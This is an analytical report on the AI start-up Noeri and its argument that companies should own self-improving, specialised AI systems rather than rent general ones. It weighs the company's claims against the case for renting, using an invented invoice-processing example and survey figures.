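# Noeri's thesis that companies should own AI systems that keep improving themselves

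## What Noeri launched and what it has disclosed

Noeri is an AI company with offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Zurich. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, both professors of computer science at Stanford University, founded it in 2026 and are its co-chief executives. They launched it publicly on 16 November 2026, with $110 million from investors. Its software lets an organisation build and own AI systems for its line of work that improve from the work they do. Choi and Guestrin argue that this would serve most organisations better than renting a general system from one of a few large suppliers, and that a world with many AIs would be better than a world with one.

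Noeri chose its name to match its thesis. The company's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, gives the name as the plural of *noerus*, "intelligent, gifted with understanding", with the stress on the second syllable. The word is Latin, according to Kim's *Noeri AI* (2026).

### Models, weights and agents

A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a scanned document, into an output, such as an answer or a list of figures. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer sets during training. The computer feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a huge number of times. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged after training, so handling requests doesn't alter them. Anyone who has the weights can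 run the model and change it.

The developer of an *open-weight model* lets other people download the weights and run them under a licence. The training data and code often stay private, so less is shared than with ordinary open-source software. A company uses a *rented model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, through a provider's service without holding the weights. It sends requests over the internet and usually pays by the amount of text that goes in and out. Most *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are closed, and customers can only rent them. A company that does not want to run its own computers can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, and it could take the same weights elsewhere.

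*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks. A hospital might train a general model further on discharge letters, for example. This changes the model's weights, so the hospital must either hold the weights itself or have the provider do the training. Some sellers of closed models do the training for customers but keep the resulting weights on their own machines, so a customer can't take its fine-tuned model elsewhere.

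An *agent* is a model set up to carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or code. A program around the model passes its output to the right tool, feeds the result back in, and repeats this until the task is done. How well an agent performs depends in large part on things outside the model's weights: the written instructions at the start of each task, the tools, and the choice of model for each step. A model that makes this choice is called an *orchestrator*. The instructions, tools and rules for choosing models are text and ordinary software, which a company can own and edit while renting every model it uses. "Owning your AI" can therefore mean owning only these parts or owning the weights as well.

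### The founders and their team

Choi has worked mainly on language and reasoning. According to Kim, she studied computer engineering at Seoul National University, earned her doctorate at Cornell, taught at the University of Washington, became a senior research director at Nvidia and joined the Stanford faculty in 2025. Her subjects have included commonsense reasoning (the everyday inferences people rarely spell out) and pluralistic alignment (building AI that reflects differing human values rather than an average of them). More recently she has turned to AI for science. She is a MacArthur Fellow, and TWIML AI's *Yejin Choi* lists ten awards for best or outstanding papers and two Test of Time awards for older ones.

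Guestrin has the longer commercial record. He co-created XGBoost, a free software library that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. He also co-founded the machine-learning company Turi and led machine learning and AI at Apple after it bought Turi in 2016. He now directs the Stanford AI Lab, and Noeri is his seventh start-up. Noeri describes his research on *continual learning* as central to its work. Continual learning means learning new things after deployment while keeping what was learned before. Guestrin and Choi had already spent years on self-improving systems at the University of Washington, according to *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026).

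Besides the two founders, Noeri names 17 people as its founding team. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a professor at the University of California San Diego, has spent more than a decade training language agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when they work. The team also includes Danqi Chen, Andreas Krause, Jonas Hübotter, Thomas Kleine Buening, Pan Lu, Jaehun Jung and Ximing Lu. Several of the 17 have published on learning after deployment and on automated discovery. Those papers are evidence of what the staff can do in research, but not of whether the product does the same things for paying customers.

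### The money

Menlo Ventures led the round, according to Dina (2026) in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. Four more venture capital firms joined it (Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA), along with Cisco Investments, Nvidia and Snowflake as strategic investors. Noeri's home page confirms this list by showing the logos of all eight. Other launch reports are less complete. Wheatley leaves out Nvidia, and Kim mentions only Menlo and the three strategic investors. The amount each investor contributed is not public.

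A strategic investor is an operating company that invests in a start-up whose business is related to its own. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train and run models, Cisco sells networking equipment, and Snowflake runs a cloud service for storing and analysing business data. All three would plausibly gain if many companies began training models on their own records, so their investments are weaker evidence for Noeri's thesis than they might look. Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo, gave Kim's paper a different reason for investing, saying that few teams bring world-class academic research straight into companies.

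*Noeri Raises $110 Million in Funding Led by Menlo Ventures* (Chaturvedi, 2026) reports that Noeri will spend the money on research and development and on hiring researchers and engineers in both cities. The idea for the company came partly from a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. Choi and Guestrin built a small model for the team, and Choi told Bloomberg that it did better than GPT-5 on the team's research.

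### The improvement loop as Noeri describes it

An *improvement loop* is a repeated cycle of doing work, recording outcomes, proposing a change, testing it, and adopting or rejecting it. Choi and Guestrin call a system that runs such a loop while in use a *living system*. Noeri's home page lists four steps in the loop: the AI works in production (on a company's real tasks), learns from the outcomes, upgrades its tools and models, and finds further gains and opportunities.

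Noeri says its AI learns from every task, failure and correction, with little need for labelled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer, usually the expensive part of training a specialised model). The AI is also supposed to refine its tools and make new ones where the old ones fall short. According to the company, the AI trains its own models on the customer's work, in addition to choosing among existing ones, so that each part of a job runs on the model that does it best. Noeri says it measures quality and cost on the customer's own tasks and by the customer's own standards, rather than on a public benchmark.

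The launch reports list more clearly what can change: the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, the models themselves. They add that each proposed change comes with an explanation and that a person has to approve it before it takes effect. Dina and Wheatley both compare this to code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the product.

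It is not entirely clear how these two descriptions fit together. In the product section of its home page, Noeri invites the customer to let the AI "self-improve" and does not mention approval. In its research section, it says that it runs every experiment in production. If a person must approve each change first, then either the experiments come after approval, or the new version runs on live tasks beforehand in some harmless way, for instance alongside the old version with the new version's output discarded. The second is common practice in software and would reconcile the descriptions. Noeri has not said which it does.

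Noeri's system works with both closed and open-weight models, but a customer using a closed model can make only three of the four kinds of change defined above in full. It can rewrite the instructions, add tools and move steps from one model to another, but it can change the weights only through whatever fine-tuning service the provider sells.

### One cycle, in an invented example

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to process 20,000 supplier invoices a week. The company and the numbers are invented, and Noeri has not described its own procedure in this detail. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, compares the two, and either books the payment or holds the invoice for a clerk. A rented frontier model does every step and costs ten cents per invoice.

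The system records what happens to each invoice. Clerks overrule the agent about 1,200 times a week, or 6% of the time, and about 700 of those cases have the same cause. Certain suppliers list freight on a separate line, which brings the total above the purchase order. The agent holds these invoices, and the clerks release them every time.

The system uses this record to draw up two proposals. The first is to add an instruction to compare only the lines for goods, and a tool, a short program that checks the supplier's contract to see whether the wholesaler pays for freight. The second is to switch invoice reading, which accounts for seven of the ten cents, to a small open-weight model that could do it for one cent.

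The system then tests the changes on 1,000 past invoices that it had set aside and not used to find the pattern. The existing agent gets 60 of them wrong, 35 because of freight. With the first change, it gets 32 wrong. Thirty of the freight errors disappear, but two new errors appear where a contract has contradictory terms. With both changes, the cost drops to four cents an invoice, but errors rise to 45 because the small model misreads faint scans.

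The finance manager receives both proposals with an explanation and these figures. She approves the first. She rejects the second because it would save $1,200 a week but add 13 errors per thousand, or 260 corrections a week. At ten minutes each, those would take her clerks about 43 hours, which would cost more than the change saves. The agent goes back to work with its new instruction and tool. In the next cycle, the system might fine-tune the small model on faint scans that the clerks have typed out by hand, then propose it again with a new test. That fine-tuning would be the first time the loop changed a model's weights.

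Even in this simple example, if the agent books a wrong payment and no clerk opens the invoice, nobody corrects the error and the system records the job as a success. The manager also bases the decision on a test that the system itself ran. Neither problem is unique to Noeri, but how well a real loop works will depend a good deal on how its makers handle them, and Noeri has so far said little about that in public.

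### "Self-improving" in two senses

Other companies use the same word for something more ambitious. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* describes Recursive as a start-up that wants to build AI that improves AI, and then apply the approach to other sciences. Recursive's founders call this the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Noeri's product improves one customer's system for one kind of work, and a person can refuse each step.

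The two are not entirely separate, since Noeri's researchers also want to automate the building of AI. But improving an invoice agent does not by itself make it better at designing invoice agents, and Noeri's account of the product does not require it to.

### Four research themes

Noeri sorts its research under four verbs, each with a question.

*Create* is about whether a machine can learn to build AI. This heading covers systems that optimise themselves, make their own tools, and generate their own training data and curricula (the order in which a model meets its examples, say from easy to hard).

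*Own* is about how little data and computing power it takes to master a domain, not about contracts or property. The reasoning seems to be that a company can own a specialised model only if it can afford to make one, and the methods are ways of making that cheaper. One is *distillation*, training a model to imitate the outputs of another, often larger, model. Another is what Noeri calls lightweight updates. Noeri does not name a technique, but a common one leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones that are added to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, this technique with its size setting at 16 trains two strips of 4,096 by 16 instead. Together they contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original number.

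*Evolve* is about how AI can keep learning after deployment without *forgetting*, or losing earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Noeri's researchers work on learning from rich feedback, such as a clerk's note on what went wrong rather than just a pass or fail, and on learning at test time. The latter includes *test-time training*, which changes a model's weights while it works on a problem to help it solve that problem.

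*Discover* covers how AI finds answers that no one has found before, using search, reasoning, and teams of models that propose, test and refine ideas. Dina reports that Noeri wants its systems to work with scientists on problems such as finding new molecules and proteins, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and learning from the results. The company expects smaller specialised models to make that kind of search affordable.

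Some of these questions seem at odds with the product claims. Under *Evolve*, the page lists how to keep learning after deployment without forgetting as an open research problem, but its product section says the customer's AI learns on the job. Both can be true if the product relies mostly on easier kinds of change, such as new instructions and tools, which don't cause forgetting in the strict sense because the model's weights don't change. A new instruction can still break a case that used to work, but a person can read it and remove it. Only the claim that the AI trains its own models depends directly on an answer to the research question.

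### What is not public

Noeri did not disclose its valuation, as Dina notes, citing Bloomberg. The home page and launch coverage include no customer names or prices. The home page has a contact form with a field for the agent a company wants to improve or build, which suggests that Noeri settles terms case by case, but that is a guess. The same sources contain no technical report on the system and no results from a customer's operations. The closest thing to a performance figure is Choi's comparison with GPT-5, which comes from the university project that led to the company. All reporting on the product up to early December 2026 appears to date from the launch week.

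Noeri's launch material leaves out several details that matter more to a prospective buyer than the company's valuation. It does not specify which models Noeri starts from when it trains a customer's own, or whether the training and the finished system run on the customer's machines, on Noeri's, or in a cloud that one of them rents. Noeri promises that customers keep ownership of their data and of the workflows and models they build, and its press release, *Noeri, Founded by Leading Stanford AI Professors, Launches with $110 Million* (2026), puts building and owning AI in the headline. But the launch material does not specify whether a customer that leaves can take the weights and run them without Noeri's software, or keep running the improvement loop.

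Measuring gains on each customer's own tasks also makes outside checking harder. This is a sensible way to measure, because a wholesaler cares about its own invoices rather than a score on someone else's test. But the figures belong to the customer, and no two customers' figures are comparable. Unless Noeri or its customers publish some of them, and explain what the old system was and who measured the gains, the case for the product rests on the founders' records, their team's academic papers, and what other people have found with similar methods.

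## Noeri's case for owned, improving and plural AI

Choi and Guestrin have no customer results to cite yet, so they have made their case mainly by argument. They wrote an essay for the launch, *The Plural of Intelligence*. Noeri's home page quotes one passage from it and Wheatley quotes another, and both founders said more in interviews and statements that week. According to the home page, a company builds specialised AIs from its own data and know-how, and these keep learning from real work, combine to tackle its hardest problems and "remain entirely yours".

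Noeri claims that companies should own their AI, that the AI should keep improving after deployment, and that the world would be better off with many AIs than with one. Noeri presents these claims as a single vision, but a person could accept any one and reject the other two, so each needs its own argument. Choi and Guestrin don't number their premises and leave a few unstated, so anyone who numbers them has to supply the missing ones.

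### Owning the AI

Choi and Guestrin compare a centralised AI to a consultant. Few companies, they write, would "build their core operations on a single consultant" who also works for all their competitors, can change the terms at any time and can never join the staff. In their view, a company that relies on a single centralised AI accepts exactly that arrangement. Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

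1. A company that rents a central AI gets the same help as every competitor that rents it.
2. The supplier can change the price, the rules of use or the model itself without the company's agreement.
3. The company can't bring the AI in-house, because the supplier keeps the weights.
4. No sensible company would run its core operations on a consultant under those conditions, and it should be as careful with an AI that does the same work.
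5. The company can get an AI of its own that does the work well enough, at a cost it can bear.
6. So it should own the AI that runs its core operations.

A client might dislike a consultant who advises everyone because the consultant could carry secrets from one client to the next, or could give every client the same good advice. A rented model can carry secrets between customers only if the supplier trains it on what they send, since a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its customers. Sameness is the more general complaint because a rented model can give every customer the same advice even if no secrets leak.

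Others have noticed the sameness too. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, describes an essay by Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor that divides a consultant's value into analysis, judgment, coordination, credibility and accountability. They argue that AI already does analysis very well, but that a company gains no edge from it when its rivals can rent the same model and get the same answers. That is close to what Choi and Guestrin think. But Moshtagi and Kapoor conclude that the advantage moves to implementation, the organisational work of getting a recommendation accepted and carried out, and a company can do that work well with a rented model. They also note that the AI labs are building their own deployment teams to help customers use models. If that continues, the supplier of a central AI will also be a consultant in the ordinary sense.

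The complaint about changing terms applies to model updates as well as price. In the invented invoice example, the wholesaler's finance manager approved a new instruction because of a test on 1,000 past invoices. If the supplier then replaces the model with a newer version, the test no longer covers the system that books the payments, even if the new version is better on average. A wholesaler that held the weights could keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

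The argument is narrower than the slogan about building and owning AI. It applies to core operations, so a company could rent a chatbot for drafting emails without contradicting it. It is also about a *single* consultant, and the complaint about changing terms is weaker when a customer can easily switch suppliers.

The claim depends most on the fifth premise, that an adequate AI of the company's own is within reach. The first four premises show only that renting has drawbacks, which companies often accept when the alternative is worse. In the launch statement Kim quotes, Choi says that very few experts know how to develop AI, and that organisations of many kinds should be able to build AI suited to their own expertise and needs. If Choi is right, most companies can't meet the fifth premise today without help, which Noeri is offering. It remains unclear whether a customer would still depend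 on an outside consultant, in this case Noeri.

### Improving at work

Noeri says that most AI models stop learning when their training ends, as Dina reports, while its own systems keep getting better on the job. The argument behind this doesn't mention ownership:

1. Staff correct a company's AI as they work, and their corrections contain know-how that no public text contains.
2. Most models stop learning when training ends, so a correction leaves the model as it was.
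3. Unless somebody records the lesson elsewhere, the company loses it and the AI repeats the mistake.
4. A system can turn such corrections into better work without spoiling what it already does well, and for less than the improvement is worth.
5. So a company is better served by an AI that keeps improving from its own work.

The statement that models stop learning is true of the weights but could mislead, because suppliers keep releasing new versions, and a new version may well read invoices better than the old one. The lessons a company loses are those specific to its own business. A new version still won't contain information about which of the wholesaler's contracts cover freight, because nobody outside the wholesaler knows that.

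Nor does it have to lose them, since an employee can write a correction into the agent's instructions by hand. The more plausible complaint is that in a busy office nobody does. In the invoice example, the clerks spent a few seconds releasing each wrongly held invoice, and it was no one's job to ask why the wrong holds kept happening. Software that read the record and proposed a rule would be useful there, even if the rule was obvious once written down.

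Guestrin also said in the launch announcement that every company Noeri talks to is "riding the same curve", either paying more for the best model or settling for worse results from a cheaper one. Choi told Bloomberg much the same, according to Wheatley, describing organisations that must choose between fees they can't afford and a less effective model.

The curve plots cost per task against quality, with each general-purpose model as a point. Once models that are both more expensive and worse than a rival are excluded, the rest form a rising line. A company that switches between these models moves along the line. To get above it, the company needs something the general models lack, such as knowledge of its own task. In the invoice example, the version with the small model, which the manager turned down, was still both cheaper and more accurate than the original agent. This illustrates what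 leaving the curve would mean, but the example is invented, so it isn't evidence that real companies can do it.

Leaving the curve and continuing to learn are different achievements, though Noeri tends to present them together. A company might fine-tune a small model once, get better and cheaper results than any general model gives it, and never update the model again. The two are connected because the curve moves as suppliers release better and cheaper models. A specialised system that was ahead in March may be behind by September unless it has also improved.

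The fourth premise matters most here, especially the words "without spoiling what it already does well". Nearly any system can change in response to a correction, but it is much harder to change in the right way hundreds of times without losing earlier abilities. Noeri's own researchers list learning without forgetting among their open problems.

### Many AIs with many owners

The passage on Noeri's home page offers a choice between two futures. In one, intelligence grows as life and culture have grown, in many forms, and the people who know a problem best build and own the AI for it. In the other, a few people own one superintelligence "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots". As an argument:

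1. Every AI has blind spots, kinds of case that it gets wrong without noticing.
2. If everyone relies on one AI, everyone makes its mistakes at the same time, and no differently made system is left to expose them.
3. AIs that different people build for different problems have different blind spots.
4. If a few people own the only powerful AI, they also decide what everyone else may use it for.
5. So a world of many AIs with many owners is safer and fairer than a world with one.

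Using different models would make it less likely that a blind spot harms every company at once, but it wouldn't reduce the average number harmed. Suppose that 1,000 companies use AI to screen payments, a new kind of fraud appears, and any given model has a 5% chance of missing it. If all the companies use one model, there is a 95% chance that none of them loses money and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. If each has its own model and the blind spots are unrelated, usually between 36 and 64 companies will lose money, but the average is 50 in both cases.

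Plurality therefore prevents all the companies from failing at once, though it doesn't make the average AI any better. About 950 companies would still have systems that caught the fraud, and they could alert the others. This is a large benefit to a bank regulator but hardly any to a single company, whose own chance of being hit is 5% with or without plurality. A company whose own model is weaker than the shared one, with say an 8% chance of missing the fraud, is worse off.

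The sum works only if the blind spots are unrelated, and the plural claim depends on this premise more than on any other. If all 1,000 companies download the same open-weight model and fine-tune it lightly, they will own 1,000 AIs that may share a blind spot from the original. Choi and Guestrin's comparison with life and culture suggests an answer, that systems that start out alike will diverge as they learn from different work. They may, but the comparison can't show how far they will diverge, which has to be measured.

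The premise about power doesn't depend on AI having blind spots, since an AI that never made a mistake would still give its few owners a great deal of control over everybody else. But the premise assumes a future with one AI, or at least very few owners. The passage doesn't mention a future in which, say, six large suppliers compete and everyone rents from them. Six may still be too few for Choi and Guestrin, but that danger is different from a single superintelligence and needs a different argument.

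### How the claims come apart

The wholesaler could satisfy any one of these claims without the others. For example, it could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on last year's invoices and run it unchanged for years. It would then own its AI outright, but the AI would not keep learning.

The wholesaler could also rent an AI that learns. The supplier would record the clerks' corrections, work out improvements and apply them on its own machines, perhaps by updating a fine-tuned version that only the wholesaler can use. The wholesaler would get steadily better service without owning the AI or its improvements.

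The wholesaler could also want a world of many AIs and go on renting. A hundred small firms might each build a specialised model and rent it out, and the wholesaler might use one to read invoices and another to check contracts. That world would be plural in a valid sense, because it would have many builders and owners, even though the customers would own nothing.

The project that led to Noeri combined a small model with OpenAI's older models. Choi and Guestrin made the small model for the Stanford team, and according to Wheatley it had learned how to use the OpenAI models. The system's success against GPT-5 is evidence for specialised systems that can beat the cost curve. It is much weaker evidence for ownership, because the system still relied on models that OpenAI owned and could withdraw.

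The claims also differ in who benefits. Owning and improving AI are supposed to be good for the company that pays, while plurality is good for everyone. A single company's purchase hardly changes how many AIs there are in the world, so a finance director could fully agree with the argument about blind spots and still rent the best model available. If companies' purchases are to bring about plural AI, owning has to be worth the money for other reasons.

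But Noeri's claims do support each other, which is probably the best argument for combining them. After two years, a rented system that learns will contain thousands of small lessons about how the wholesaler works, and the supplier will hold them. Leaving would mean starting again, so the supplier can raise its price by nearly as much as starting again would cost. Ownership therefore matters more as a system learns more. Ownership also looks better if the system improves, because a static model that a company has bought will slowly fall behind the ones it could rent. And if many companies own systems that learn from their own work, those systems should come to differ somewhat, whether or not any of the companies cares about variety.

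### Where the ideas come from

Choi was interested in small models well before she had a company to promote. The World Economic Forum's profile *Yejin Choi* describes her research as aiming to democratise generative AI with smaller but powerful language models, and to scale up intelligence with smarter algorithms. In its May issue, Stanford's *The Moment* (2026) called her "the contrarian in the room" and described a career spent on questions about common sense and scale that the biggest AI companies would rather skip. Common sense is a natural place to look for blind spots, because people seldom think to test an AI on things everybody knows.

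Noeri's thesis goes further than this research in two ways. More organisations can afford to build a small model, but its size doesn't determine who owns it, and a large supplier can rent out small models as easily as big ones. Choi's work on pluralistic alignment doesn't imply many AIs either. A single model might in principle reflect a wide range of human values and answer different people differently. To argue for many AIs with many owners, one has to add that no central owner would do this well, or that no central owner should do it.

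Guestrin made his best-known statement on the subject more recently, in September 2026, at the IA40 Summit of Madrona, the Seattle venture capital firm. He argued against a future in which one or two companies control intelligence because they own the models. Kim dates Noeri's founding to May, so Guestrin had been running the company for about four months by then, and in November Madrona appeared on the list of its investors. The speech was therefore an early version of Noeri's pitch, given at an investor's event, and shouldn't count as a view he reached independently of the company, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. His research on continual learning is better evidence that he held at least the second claim beforehand.

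### Others who want companies to shape their own models

Wheatley names Thinking Machines Lab as another supporter of a future with many models. The company, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a cloud service for fine-tuning models, in 2025. Customers decide what to train on, how to train and when the result is good enough, while Thinking Machines runs the computers.

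Tinker suits people who already know how to train a model but don't want to manage the hardware. Choi says such experts are scarce. Noeri is aiming at companies that have none, so its software is supposed to find weaknesses and propose fixes itself. A fix may be a new instruction or tool that requires no training. Tinker also has no improvement loop of its own, though a customer with good engineers could build one around it and retrain its model every week. Both companies think organisations should shape their own models, but they disagree, in effect, about how much of the skill the seller has to provide.

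webAI, a company in Austin, Texas, has a motto that could pass for Noeri's: "Own Your Intelligence". Its argument is mostly about location. According to YesPress' *webAI*, a rather promotional company profile, David Stout and two co-founders started it in 2019 on the bet that the most valuable AI would run on devices people already own and not in central clouds. Hospitals, manufacturers, defence contractors and financial firms often can't send their most sensitive data to an outside cloud, for legal or security reasons, so webAI sells them the means to train and run models on their own hardware. One of its products links Apple computers into a private cluster.

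For such a customer, the main problem with the consultant is that it works off the premises. webAI therefore makes a stricter promise than Noeri about whose machines train and run the system, which Noeri has disclosed little about. But a model on a hospital's own computers isn't a living system unless something keeps updating it, and the profile emphasizes privacy and control. It cites a reported valuation of about $2.5 billion for 2026. If that figure is right, investors see a market for owned AI even without Noeri's claim about improvement, though a valuation doesn't prove that customers do better than they would by renting.

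An academic version of the plural claim is older than any of these products. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticised the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform people in one field after another. It argued that this vision treats intelligence as autonomous when it is really social, and tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite". Noeri expresses much the same view of intelligence on its home page, where it writes that people's differences are the source of their collective intelligence. Choi's remark about a very small number of experts refers to the same elite.

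Siddarth and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with Noeri's remedy, however. They want AI to take part in and add to human creativity and cooperation, and they object to autonomy as a goal no matter who owns the system. A living system takes over some of the work of noticing problems and devising improvements, with a person approving the result. Company ownership also spreads power only to companies. The home page describes AI in the hands of "those who know their problems best", and at the invented wholesaler those people are the clerks. Their corrections teach the system about freight charges and faint scans, but the wholesaler would own what the system learned.

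## The case for renting, and for owning only what surrounds the model

PayPal fine-tuned a small model of its own for an agent that helps shoppers research and buy products, and has since decided to do less fine-tuning. The model became more accurate, but internal testing, done before any customer used the agent, showed that it still wasn't accurate enough. Ren Zhang, PayPal's global head of AI product, said the company changed course because fine-tuning needs specialists and has to be repeated for every new model PayPal adopts (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Most of the case for renting follows from those two reasons.

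### General models keep moving

A specialised model loses its lead as suppliers release better general ones, and the company has to train again on a newer base model to regain it. A company that rents gets the newer model without any training, and prices for a given quality keep falling. So a custom model may fall behind before the company has recovered the cost of building it.

GPT-5 shows how quickly a model can be replaced. OpenAI released it in August 2025, announced its retirement in June 2026 and will shut it down on 11 December. In the summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Choi says her small system beat GPT-5 on the Stanford team's research, but a customer deciding today would want to see it compared with a current model.

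Large companies seem to find the argument persuasive. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies, most with over $1 billion in revenue, and more than a third preferred closed models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). They cited the speed at which models improve, a shortage of AI staff and, to the firm's surprise, data security. Start-ups often fine-tune open-weight models, but the large companies had moved away from fine-tuning, towards writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models. However, Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI, and the sample wasn't random. Up to two-thirds of the executives also didn't state a preference for closed models.

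Zhang's first reason is again the staff shortage. A company with its own model needs people who can train it, keep it secure and notice when it goes wrong, whereas a supplier spreads that cost over all its customers. Idle computers are also expensive. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of organisations running AI in daily use said the specialised chips they use sit idle at least half the time. A chip that works half the time costs twice as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. This is a stronger argument against reserving hardware than against owning weights, because a company can own the weights and pay a hosting firm by use.

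### The consultant, complaint by complaint

Choi and Guestrin compare a rented model to a consultant who advises every competitor, changes terms at will and can never join the staff. People who favour renting have a good answer to the first complaint, a partial answer to the second and a rather weak answer to the third.

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ruled out training on a customer's data without the customer's agreement. Personal accounts had looser terms, so an employee who pasted a contract into a private chatbot account could undo that protection. A supplier that promises not to train on data may still store it. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) describes suppliers beginning to compete over "zero data retention", under which the supplier keeps no copy of what a customer sends. She adds that companies increasingly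 want guaranteed control of their data, and a supplier's promise may not be enough for them.

Two wholesalers can rent the same model and still get different results, because each gives it different contracts, instructions and tools. That weakens the remaining complaint about renting, that every competitor gets the same advice. In ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI*, a survey of companies that build AI products, 49% said they set themselves apart mainly through the application around the model. These companies were judging their own products, but their answers are relevant because their competitors can rent the same models.

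The second complaint overstates the problem by saying "at will". OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It makes an exception for safety and legal compliance, and some customers may be able to pay for continued access after the shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice, and Google listed retirement dates for its Gemini models, typically about a year after release. But OpenAI's current list shows only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. That is half the general minimum, and there is no explanation in the list.

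The third complaint holds up best. Customers can't download a closed model's weights, and OpenAI is phasing out the nearest substitute, fine-tuning on the supplier's machines. In May 2026 the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers. In July it shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new versions. They can keep using the versions they have until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 mini is eight days after training ends. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning this model would be wasted. Much of it will be, although the developer can reuse the training examples.

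Google still sold fine-tuning for some Gemini models in 2025, while Anthropic offered it only for one older, small model, through Amazon's cloud. Someone who favours renting would say that a company needs to keep its knowledge in-house but not the model, and can write most of that knowledge into instructions. That is fair if the knowledge can be written down. In the invented invoice example, the supplier of freight rules could fit them into a paragraph, but a knack for reading faint scans is much harder to put into words.

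The word "single" may not be accurate either. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. By contrast, a commentary in Fortune (2026) says the typical large company signed one contract with a frontier supplier in 2024 and sent everything through it. Both could be roughly true if many of the extra models are only being tested.

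### Switching takes longer than it should

The freedom to leave is worth less if leaving is slow. In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether the company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it, and 47% said yes. Marshall reports how those replacements went:

| Outcome | Share of those who replaced a model |
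|---|---|
| Almost no effort | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (part of the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and needed rework, or the company went back to the old model | 45% |

Many of these companies probably stayed with the same supplier. A 2025 Menlo Ventures survey, summarised in the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, found that 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier in the past year, while only 11% had changed supplier. Perhaps most teams were content, but the figures don't show that customers regularly use their freedom to leave.

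### What Noeri might reply

Noeri hasn't published a detailed answer to the case for renting, so the replies here are inferences from its launch material.

Noeri could point to the end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example of the consultant changing the terms. Customers who used the service to specialise a model will lose it on OpenAI's schedule. If they had fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the weights, it would still work in February.

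Noeri could also use Zhang's objection as an argument for owning. Fine-tuning again for every new model is expensive because specialists do it by hand. If software stores the examples and tests and can repeat the training, each better open-weight model becomes a better starting point, and general progress helps owners as well as renters. This seems to me the most important reply, but it holds only if the software can do what PayPal's specialists did, including deciding when the result isn't good enough. Noeri hasn't yet published any results showing that it can.

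A third reply concerns cost. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) describes a survey, published by Menlo in November, which found that the average large company spent about 2.5 times its planned AI budget, though the median company spent only 1.2 times its budget. A few heavy users account for most of the overrun. Owners also pay for more computing as their use grows, but they don't pay a supplier's margin on the model.

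The figures on switching support Noeri's thesis less than they might appear to. An owner can choose when to change models, which is a real advantage over a renter with a shutdown date. But an owner who changes models has to adapt the same instructions and tools as a renter, and then train the new model as well.

### Owning everything except the model

Some people in the industry think the choice between renting and owning is the wrong one to argue about. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that a business should worry less about picking the wrong side than about depending so heavily on one supplier that it can't realistically leave. He works for Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems, so he has something to gain from customers who use several models. Even setting his interest aside, the position makes sense. A company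 owns its data, tests, instructions and workflows, and rents whichever model currently does best on them.

The tests probably matter most. The invented wholesaler has 1,000 past invoices with the right answers. When a rival supplier offers a cheaper model, the wholesaler can run the invoices through it and know by the next day how many the model gets wrong. Without the tests, the wholesaler would have to trust the rival's sales team or experiment on live payments. The instructions and workflows give the new model most of what the old one had, and the record of corrections helps engineers fix what breaks.

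This protects the wholesaler's bargaining power because a supplier can raise its price only until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. Suppose the wholesaler pays ten cents an invoice for 20,000 invoices a week, or $104,000 a year, and a rival offers an equally good model at the same price. If moving would take an engineer eight weeks at $4,000 a week, it would cost $32,000, and the present supplier could charge about 31% more for a year before the wholesaler would save money by leaving. If the wholesaler used good tests and tidy instructions to cut the move to two weeks, without training a model, the move would cost $8,000 and the supplier could charge only about 8% more.

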